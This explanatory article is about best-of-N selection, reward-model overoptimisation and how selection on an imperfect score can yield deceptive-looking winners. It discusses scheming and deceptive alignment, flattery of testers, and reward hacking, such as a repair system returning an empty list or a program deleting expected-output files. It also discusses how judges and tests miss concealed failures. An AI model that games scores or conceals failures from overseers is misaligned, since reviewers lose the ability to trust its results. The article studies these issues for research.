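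Best-of-N has some protection against extreme errors, because it can make a candidate at most N times as likely, however large the error in its score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies the rule that gets the highest average score for a given KL. This rule multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger selection. At λ = 0.5, overrating a candidate by one point makes it about 7 times as likely as an equally good one scored correctly, and at λ = 0.25, about 55 times as likely. The paper proves that the loss from using a proxy with this rule grows exponentially with the error's size and with 1/λ.

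### Which Goodhart effects can best-of-N produce?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a proxy can fail under selection into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant, who had proposed the list earlier, wrote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2018) that there are at least four.

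*Regressional* Goodhart is the usual loss from selecting on a proxy that is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, but is still likely to be better than a random one. Best-of-N has this effect whenever the score contains independent error.

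*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal is different at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond the data and considers it harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length in answers that are far too long. Best-of-N can select such answers if the generator occasionally writes them and N is large enough to include one. With a small N, it mostly chooses among ordinary outputs, where the score is more likely to track the goal.

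*Causal* Goodhart involves a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that intervening on such a proxy may leave the goal unchanged. Best-of-N selects among existing outputs rather than intervening on the proxy. If this generator's longer reports are sounder because thorough analysis produces both length and soundness, choosing the longest report still favours thorough analysis. Telling the generator to write more would add length without the thoroughness.

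But the reward model may have learned the correlation between length and quality from other data. Longer answers might be better across different questions but no better among answers to the same question. Selecting for length then makes answers longer without improving them. Gao and colleagues classify cases like this as causal Goodhart and expect them to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments.

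*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone to game the proxy. The selection step doesn't do this, so the generator would have to anticipate how the observer will score it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to do this, but the agents that re-ran their evaluations in 2026 were doing it crudely. However, best-of-N can also select a failure that the observer misses even if the generator wasn't trying to hide it.

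### Measuring the rise and fall

To find out where more samples start to hurt, researchers need the true value of a very large number of answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they ran best-of-N with each proxy and checked the gold scores of the winning answers.

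The average gold score rose with N, levelled off and then fell. It closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a random draw scores zero on average. The constant a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000. The prediction held up well.

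The formula fits the value-plus-error model. For normal scores, the winner's true value, measured in standard deviations of the true value, is roughly √2 × d times the correlation between score and true value. In this model b is zero, and a = 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the initial shortfall of the gold score behind the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart in this simple normal model can't make the gold score fall, so some other effect must have caused the fall in their experiments.

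The peak is where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero:

d = a / (2b)

Substituting this back gives a peak height of a²/(4b). The gain disappears completely at d = a/b, twice as far out.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about N = 1,400.

| N | d | Gold score with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
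| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen candidates achieve about four fifths of the largest possible gain. The gain changes so little near its peak that 60,000 candidates do almost as well as 100. It disappears entirely only at about 200 billion candidates.

A worse proxy greatly lowers the best N. If b doubles to 0.4, the KL at the peak falls to a quarter of its previous value, and because N grows exponentially with KL, the best N falls from 1,400 to 12. At N = 1,400, the winner is then no better than a random draw. The proxy score keeps rising as N grows, so it doesn't show this decline alone.

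In the experiments, a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons made the proxy substantially better. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter generator and gained less from selection, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

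The curve is an average over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look very different. In one example, a small proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

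On this riddle, the best of ten samples was the correct answer, a sponge, but the proxy scored "a tornado" higher once that answer appeared among the samples. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring "a pothole" above "a sponge".

The study's main limitation is that it measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention that people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked, which their set-up can't capture. They also warn that similarities between the gold and proxy models, both built on the GPT-3 architecture, could make the results unrepresentative.

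### How much data does a given N need?

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the effect of training data. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model there is a large stock of possible answers whose true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The observer knows only the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that no selection method with a KL of at most K can gain more than

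σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K is the usual one for normal scores. The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a new question. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so selection can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normal draws is at most about √(2 × log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average.

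Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further selection can't raise this limit and may start to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). The KL of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the largest N worth using grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, for example, the largest N worth using would be about 550 with 10,000 comparisons and about 5,400 with 100,000. The limit on the gain would rise only from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

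These figures are upper limits. The researchers also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, but with √M in place of M and, for small budgets, a smaller constant. The theory therefore leaves open whether the safe N grows more like M or more like √M.

To test the theory, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N. With the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for one in M. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with a rule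 that weights candidates exponentially by score.

The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxies, log M without the root explained 99.0% of the variation, which was not a statistically significant difference from the fit with the root, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The larger proxies did favour the square root.

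The experiments tested the height of the peak, but the advice on how large K should be comes from the theory. Following that advice exactly would also require knowing p, a stylised measure of how much the comparisons reveal about new questions, which the researchers don't estimate. A developer would still have to check the true value of some winners at several values of N to find where the curve turns down.

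## Why can the winner look deceptive when nothing meant to deceive?

The observer keeps whichever candidate looks best. If some failures look better than real successes, they win whenever they turn up, and drawing more candidates makes that more likely. The winner then fails in a way this observer can't see, so it can look carefully designed to deceive even if no candidate was meant to mislead anyone.

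### A failure that scores ten

Suppose each draw from a generator is one of three kinds, and an observer scores them out of ten.

| Kind of candidate | Share of random draws | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 90% | 2 |
| Real success | 9.9% | 8 |
| Concealed failure | 0.1% | 10 |

Suppose the candidates are data-analysis reports, scored by a reader who can't rerun the analysis. A visible failure might stop halfway or contain totals that don't add up. A real success is a sound analysis that admits some unresolved questions, for which the reader deducts two points. A *concealed failure* fails by the true standard but scores well with the reader. For example, a coding error drops the problematic rows without warning, so the results look clean and the reader gives the report full marks.

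The winner is a concealed failure if at least one of the N draws is. It is a visible failure only if all of them are, and otherwise it is a real success:

P(concealed failure) = 1 − 0.999^N

P(visible failure) = 0.9^N

P(real success) = 0.999^N − 0.9^N

| N | Visible failure | Real success | Concealed failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 5.9 |
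| 45 | 0.9% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 8.0 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 9.3 |

The chance that the winner is a real success rises to about 94.7% near N = 45, by which point visible failures have almost disappeared, and then declines. Beyond about N = 690, the winner is more likely to be a concealed failure than a real success. At about N = 2,300, it is a real success no more often than a single random draw. The observer does not see this decline because the average score keeps rising.

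The generator is the same in every row. It produces a concealed failure once in a thousand draws, which is what one might expect from an occasional slip. But someone who saw only the winners at N = 1,000 would find that nearly two thirds of them were wrong and looked perfect. They might reasonably suspect a generator that had learned what the reader can't check. (These rates are the highest that the ceiling on rare behaviour allows, since a concealed failure always wins if there is one.)

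### When concealed failures only tie

The whole effect depends on the two points between 8 and 10. Suppose concealed failures also scored 8. They would share the top score with real successes, which are 99 times as common, and the observer would pick among them at random. The chance that a concealed failure wins would be

0.01 × (1 − 0.9^N)

This is 0.65% at N = 10 and never passes 1%. Real success would climb towards 99% as the observer drew more candidates, and stay there.

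Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as N grows, the winner's chance of being correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible score. That share is zero in the original example and 99% when the two kinds tie.

Pass-or-fail tests produce ties because every program that passes gets the same mark. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined systems that keep generating programs until one passes. Extra attempts can't lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, so that probability limits the method's accuracy however many attempts are made. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and human marking of solutions persisted as N changed.

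But the 1% limit applies to a single task. Across a mix of tasks, the share of concealed failures can rise even if they only tie with real successes. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of real success per draw and no concealed failures. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance of real success and a 1% chance of concealed failure. With one draw per task, 2% of passing programs are wrong, because nearly all passing programs come from easy tasks. With 100 draws per task, most hard tasks also yield a passing program, and half of those programs are wrong. This raises the overall share to 23%.

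Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests on them. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they treated computation as free.

With graded scores, we have to measure to find out whether the top of the range contains more or fewer fakes than the level below it. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judge models and reward models. On a set of maths problems, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random pick among answers that judge models accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, worse than the 46–49% for a random pick among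 answers that a single judge accepted.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A thought experiment gives an extreme version of the same problem. A malicious superintelligent AI can only design possible futures for people to inspect, and if people approve one, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI's best strategy is to design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible under every check the inspectors will make but is terrible in ways they won't notice. A world is much more complicated than any inspection of it, so the AI can hide a lot.

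The siren world would still be possible without the malicious AI. If people searched all possible worlds for the one that best passed inspection, they could choose the siren world even though nobody had designed it. The AI was only a way to show that such worlds exist.

A *marketing world* is the world that makes the best impression, and it may be poor in every other respect. Unlike a siren world, which contains something bad along with whatever hides it, a marketing world needn't hide anything. People in a really good world get on with their lives and don't constantly announce how happy they are to an imagined inspector. Puppets could announce it all day, so the inspector would probably rate a world of puppets higher.

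Critics found a gap in this argument. The best-looking world is probably not the best one, but it isn't necessarily worse than an ordinary acceptable world. If looks and value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, picking the best-looking one is no worse on average than picking one of them at random, much as selection does no damage in the tied case.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that fakes can reach scores which real successes can't. The puppet example gives a reason to believe this, because a candidate has more ways to look good when it doesn't also have to be good. A sound report has to mention the missing data and the result that didn't replicate, and each admission lowers its score. A report that lost those rows has no such problems to admit. The premise is plausible where admitting problems lowers the score, but much less so where the observer rewards admitted limitations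 or can check the result directly.

The thought experiment also relies on an enormous search. Best-of-N sees only N candidates, and a siren world that turned up once in 10^120 draws would never be among them. (Proposals to exploit this by limiting the search belong with the question of whether random generation is safer.)

### Selection without a motive

A company chooses its managers by giving applicants exercises and tests. It notices that the people who do best often manage badly, because they have learned to game the tests. Suppose it fixes this by recruiting only people who are too honest to game the tests on purpose. These applicants still differ in their habits. Some happen to do things the tests over-reward, such as talking very confidently in a simulated meeting, and the company will still choose them as managers.

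The same reasoning applies to AI systems. If a scheming system could get a high score by behaving a certain way, a system that behaves that way by accident gets the same score, so removing the schemers from the pool doesn't fix the scoring.

Good intentions aren't sufficient, but they could still be very valuable. How valuable depends on how common accidental gaming is. If nearly all gaming is deliberate, or if deliberate gaming does far more harm, then having only honest applicants solves most of the company's problem. In the three-kinds example, suppose that removing deliberate deception cut the share of concealed failures from one in a thousand to one in a million. The best of 100 would then be a concealed failure one time in 10,000 instead of one time in ten.

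A well-known case of behaviour that looks deceptive without any intent to deceive comes from artificial life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Charles Ofria encountered it while studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with mutations. Performing certain tasks lets an organism run its code faster, and so replicate faster.

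Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, without the distraction of faster replication. So after each mutation the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as intended, and then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Through evolution, some organisms had come to stop replicating when those inputs appeared, in effect "playing dead", and to replicate quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate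 faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The organisms knew nothing of Ofria or the test, though we would call the same behaviour cheating in a person. Some mutants happened to respond to the test inputs by stopping, and the system deleted their competitors. Unlike best-of-N, the experiment involved many rounds of mutation and selection, which can build up a behaviour step by step.

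*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models the effect for AI systems. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value and an effect on a test score. A belief counts as deceptive if it does harm but improves the score, even though nothing in the simulation has a goal. Models that score well leave more copies in the next generation.

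When a belief's true value is unrelated to its effect on the test, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive before selection and about 35% are deceptive afterwards. As in the tied case, the test removes beliefs that lower the score but doesn't distinguish harmful beliefs from useful ones among the rest. When true value and effect on the test are perfectly correlated, deceptive beliefs disappear.

In another version, 10% of the beliefs initially came from a cluster that is mostly harmful and scores very well on the test, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures probably overstates the growth, because the 32% includes deceptive beliefs from the other clusters. The simulation is little evidence of how often real systems deceive, but it confirms that selection on a test can increase deception without any intent.

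### Two routes to the same behaviour

An AI system might deceive people because it has a long-term goal, and misleading them now helps it keep the freedom or power to pursue that goal later. Alternatively, the selection process might reward deception directly, because people give misleading behaviour higher scores. In that case the score is at fault, and the system needn't have any long-term goal.

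AI safety researchers have written most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has goals its designers didn't intend and hides them to achieve them. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* cites estimates of its probability ranging from under 1% to roughly 25% and higher, without endorsing any of them. It argues that deception is a much broader category, and that powerful AI systems which interact with people will sometimes deceive them unless developers take specific steps to prevent it.

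*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* divides the possible motives further. "Schemers" want influence to serve another long-term goal. "Fitness-seekers" want the reward or the influence itself. "Kludges" have a mix of narrower habits that happen to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that recognises the test cases. All three can behave identically during selection, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

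Best-of-N can favour models that flatter their testers without favouring models that scheme. Suppose a developer trains many models and keeps the one with the best test results. A model that behaves perfectly during the tests in order to misbehave later gets the same score as one that is honest throughout, so a larger N doesn't favour the schemer over the honest model. A model that has picked up a habit of flattering the testers may outscore both, and it becomes more likely to win as N grows. A schemer gains this advantage only if it also exploits the test to score higher than an honest model can.

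### Does the winner count as deceptive?

Whether the winner counts as deceptive depends on how deception is defined. The report with the dropped rows, for example, wins because its result looks so clean, and it leaves readers with a false belief though nothing meant to deceive them.

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving someone as intentionally causing a belief that one takes to be false. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) similarly defines *strategic deception* as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. It explicitly excludes flattery that a model merely absorbed from its training data, unless there is evidence that the flattery serves a goal. The winning report isn't deceptive in either sense, because the slip was an accident.

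Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is controversial. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, tries to avoid that dispute by substituting internal states that guide behaviour in the same way. Under this definition, a deceiver must represent the claim as false. It must also act as it does because it has something like a belief that the action will convince the other party and something like a desire to convince them. The report does not meet these conditions either.

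Other definitions concern only the effect. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, quoted by Thormann, proposes that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. By this standard the report is deceptive, and it would be just as deceptive if it had been drawn at random. Selection only makes the reader more likely to receive it.

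*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, defines deception by behaviour, so researchers don't have to establish intent. An agent deceives if what it tells the user is materially misleading about the task, its actions or their outcome, judged against the record of what happened. Failing a task isn't deception on its own, and neither is relying on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to doubt. An unnoticed slip in the code would probably be excused too, but claiming to have run a check that doesn't appear in the record would not.

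Other definitions depend on the behaviour's function. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) defines behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead, which allows for deception by plants, and by animals that can't form intentions. On a common view, something has a function if it exists because earlier instances had the relevant effect. The habit of stopping meets that condition in Ofria's organisms, since it became common because it got their ancestors through the test. The winning report doesn't meet it, because the report existed before the reader chose it. If a developer trained the next generator on such winners, the condition could be met, since later reports would drop awkward rows partly because earlier ones had misled readers by doing so.

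Some accounts add that the false belief has to benefit the deceiver. *AI Deception* (2025) requires a signal that systematically causes false beliefs and thereby changes the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. It uses this condition to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods without gaining anything. Thormann quotes Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, as requiring that the behaviour occur because the false beliefs serve the system's goals. A system has goals in this sense if describing it as having them helps to explain or predict what it does.

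The generator doesn't meet Dung's condition, since it would have written the same report for any reader, but the generator and the selection step together might. This combined system delivers misleading reports because readers score them highly, and treating a high score as its goal predicts its output quite well. So the answer can also depend on whether one is asking about the generator alone or the whole system.

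Thormann's main objection is that effect-based definitions can't distinguish deception from error. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when there isn't one. It convinces a user that it exists by linking to a forum post. By Tarsney's definition this is deceptive, although the model's answer matches what it represents as true. Thormann also quotes Tarsney's defence that a system able to persuade people to buy harmful products is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

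The two sides are largely answering different questions. A reader deciding whether to trust a winner needs to know how often winners mislead, which doesn't depend on intent. Intent matters for predicting what the system will do next. As Thormann argues, a strategic deceiver can adapt its story to each listener. The report with the dropped rows is the same for every reader, and anyone who reruns the analysis will find the slip. A neutral term for a selected behaviour that gives the observer a false belief, intended or not, is *deceptive-looking outcome*.

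Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from research on animals:

- *Passive* deception is like a stick insect's camouflage, which the insect can't turn off.
- *Conditioned* deception is an instinctive or learned response to a cue, like an opossum playing dead.
- *Tactical* deception happens because of its expected effect on someone's mind, like a poker player's bluff.

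The winning report is closest to the stick insect, and Ofria's organisms are closest to the opossum. Smith and colleagues want detectors that recognise strategic deception from a model's internal workings, so they deliberately exclude passive and conditioned cases. A perfect detector of this kind would correctly find no intent to deceive behind the winning report, but the reader would still have a false belief.

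### Objections

Faking a good result may be harder than getting one, and therefore rarer, because a fake has to contain both the failure and whatever conceals it. This rarity delays the point at which concealed failures start to win, but doesn't prevent it. In the example, they are 99 times rarer than real successes, and they still become the usual winners once N reaches roughly 1/p, where p is their share of random draws. Their rarity does give real protection at the values of N that most systems use.

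*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. In one project, an automatic repair system called GenProg was supposed to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct outputs, after which every candidate received a perfect score.

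Failures can also become harder to detect as generators improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using a longer set of tests to establish which programs were correct. Among wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models still write fewer wrong programs overall, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of these models' passing programs were wrong.

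A related objection is that misleading a person requires some understanding of what they will check and find convincing, which chance seems unlikely to supply. The usual reply is that trying many candidates and keeping those that get past the observer can take the place of that understanding. Ofria's organisms did no reasoning about how to pass the test, but repeated mutation and selection still produced a way to pass it.

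That reply is convincing for many rounds of selection but only partly so for a single round of best-of-N. A single round makes any behaviour at most N times as likely, so it can't get a persuasive fraud out of random typing. The generator must already be able to produce most of what makes the result persuasive. A language model usually can, because it has learned from human writing what a convincing report looks like and can write up a mistaken analysis as fluently as a sound one. Some misleading results are also easy to produce, since one wrong line of code can drop the awkward rows.

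The final objection is that "fix the selection rule" only restates the problem. One critic of the argument about managers compared it to telling programmers to write correct software. The argument's proponent largely accepted this. This leaves the narrower claim that if a schemer could win by behaving a certain way, a candidate with no scheme could win the same way, so checking candidates for bad intentions can't guarantee a good outcome.

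A different critic pointed out that the worst behaviour may occur only in situations nobody tests. A score for observed behaviour then can't rule it out, however carefully it is designed. Similarly, a reader of the reports can't detect the missing rows by any rule for judging the text if the text contains no trace of them. The reader would need more information, such as the code or the number of rows in the original data.

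### Comparing winners with unselected draws

To test whether selection is responsible in a particular case, one can check a sample of unselected draws and a sample of winners against the true standard, then compare their rates of concealed failure. A higher rate among the winners means that selection has raised it, while equal rates mean that the deceptive-looking outcomes come from the generator and reducing N won't make them rarer.

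The table shows how often the winner is a concealed failure in the original example and in two variants, where concealed failures score 8 or 7 instead of 10. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the observer prefers concealed failures to real successes.

| Score of a concealed failure | Unselected draws | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (above a real success) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
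| 8 (the same) | 0.1% | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 7 (below) | 0.1% | 0.39% | 0.0003% |

At N = 10 the rate rises in every row, even the one in which the observer prefers real successes, because selection discards visible failures and so makes everything else more common. A better measure is the share of apparent successes that are fake, which leaves out the visible failures. This share is 1% in unselected draws. Among the best-of-10 winners it is 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.6% for the three rows, so it rises only if the observer scores fakes higher than real successes. In the first row it reaches 9.5% at N = 100.

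The check has to use information the observer lacked, such as the results of rerunning the analysis. If the same reader judges both samples from the text alone, every concealed failure will count as a success and the samples will look equally good.

Finding rare failures also requires checking many samples. In the example, 1,000 unselected draws contain one concealed failure on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Iyengar's method for planning how many samples to draw relies on labelled draws, typically 8 to 64 per task. A set of 32 from one task would have only a 3% chance of including such a failure, so the method has to combine many tasks. Checking winners can be more informative. On average, 100 best-of-100 winners would include nine or ten concealed failures if these outscore real successes, and one if they tie.

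A difference between the two rates isn't evidence for or against intent, because selection would amplify a rare scheming candidate just as it would a rare slip. To test for intent, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what a model believes about its situation and seeing how its behaviour changes. For the reports, one could tell the generator in half of the runs that the reader will repeat the analysis, then compare the unselected draws. If rows go missing equally often in both halves, the omissions probably aren't a response to the reader. If they go missing mainly when the generator hasn't been told of a check, it is reacting to the observer, and selection isn't the whole explanation.

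## What happens when the score is a person's or a model's approval?

Best-of-N raises approval almost automatically, but its effect on correctness depends on the judge. In one coding experiment, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 programs raised a judge model's acceptance rate from about 47% to 88%, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Judges with a checklist for each question chose much better answers. When the score came from human approval or a model of it, selection reduced some kinds of flattery, made political arguments slightly less accurate, and helped or misled judges depending on whether an opponent could reply.

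### Sixteen programs per problem

The coding experiment comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which Chenyu Zhou published in July 2026. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises. The same model then judged each program by reading the problem and the code, without a reference solution and without running the program. Hidden unit tests, which run the program and check its results, supplied the true value.

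The judge only accepted or rejected each program, so best-of-N here amounts to picking at random among the accepted programs, if there are any. Zhou calculated results for smaller N by averaging over subsets of the same pool.

| N | Judge accepts the winner | Winner passes the hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 47% | 27% | 0.20 |
| 16 | about 88% | 29% | 0.588 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gap at N = 16 is 0.51 to 0.67, and repeating the experiment with newly generated programs gave similar results.

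Generating sixteen times as many candidates therefore produced about two more working programs per hundred problems. The judge's acceptance also became a weaker sign that a program worked. At N = 1, roughly half of the programs it accepted worked. At N = 16, at most a third did, since the judge accepted 88% of the winners and only 29% of all winners worked.

The extra programs the judge accepted may have come mostly from harder problems, as Stroebl and colleagues found on HumanEval, so the judge need not have preferred wrong programs to right ones.

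### Larger judges and other families

Zhou also had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, in some cases under both a strict and a more lenient instruction. The table shows the gap at N = 16.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (also the generator) | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
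| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

Using the larger Qwen model as the judge narrowed the gap by about a third. The gap narrowed further when that model had to write its own solution first, though this changes the selection rule. Gemma, which is from a different company, judged the generator's work little better than the generator itself did.

A negative gap means that the judge accepted fewer winners than actually worked, which isn't a sign of good judgement. In a separate check on single programs, Llama accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones under a strict instruction. Under a more balanced instruction, it accepted 97% of the correct ones and 92% of the wrong ones. It barely distinguished between them in either case, and a small change in wording moved it from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything.

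The judges also tended to miss the same errors. Requiring approval from both Qwen judges and Gemma would still let through about 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

Zhou found a similar gap on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each problem and judged them itself, and the gap at N = 16 was 0.348 under the strict instruction. This is weaker evidence than the coding result because there were few problems, 21% of the answers broke off before the end, and 32% had no final answer that the marking software could read. With only the 300 usable answers, the gap for a single draw was 0.143. It was still 0.090 when Zhou counted every unusable answer as rejected by the judge. These checks suggest that the judge overrates single answers, but the size of the gap at N = 16 is less certain.

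### The limit on the gap

The gap can be written as

gap = (share of winners that fail × share of those the judge accepts) − (share that succeed × share of those it rejects)

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate is largest when the judge accepts every winner, when it equals one minus the true success rate. In the coding experiment, that limit was 0.71 at N = 16, and the gap reached 83% of it. For single draws, the gap was only 27% of its limit. The formula implies that the judge accepted at least 83% of the winners that failed. In the check on single programs, it accepted 45% of those that failed.

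A judge cannot accept more than 100% of winners, so if the winners are right 95% of the time, the judge can overstate their success rate by at most five percentage points. How much a judge can overstate success on a task therefore depends on how often the particular generator fails at it, which may have little to do with how hard the task sounds. Qwen3-4B solved 64% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and its gap for single draws was only 0.086.

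### Agreement across a dataset and choice within a prompt

Recovery shows how much better the choices could have been, which the gap does not. It is the share of the improvement from a random pick to the oracle's pick that the judge achieves.

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, high enough that many developers would consider the judge usable. But choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that always choosing the best answer would have. GPT-5 gave its top score to the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

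Suppose a reader scores three reports on each of two datasets, one clean and one messy. The reports on the clean dataset have true values of 88, 90 and 92, and the reader scores them 92, 90 and 88. The reports on the messy dataset have true values of 48, 50 and 52, and the reader scores them 52, 50 and 48. Over all six reports, the correlation between score and true value is 0.99, because the reader can tell that reports on the clean dataset are better. But the reader ranks the reports within each dataset in reverse order, and so picks the worst report both times.

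Landesberg's data had a milder version of this problem. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so agreement about which prompts get good answers doesn't help it choose. Within a prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. Ties were also a problem, with two or more answers sharing the top score on 99% of prompts. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because any rescaling that keeps their order selects the same answer.

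The test set can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, but the judge was no better at choosing between the good answers.

Five judges scored a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
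| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

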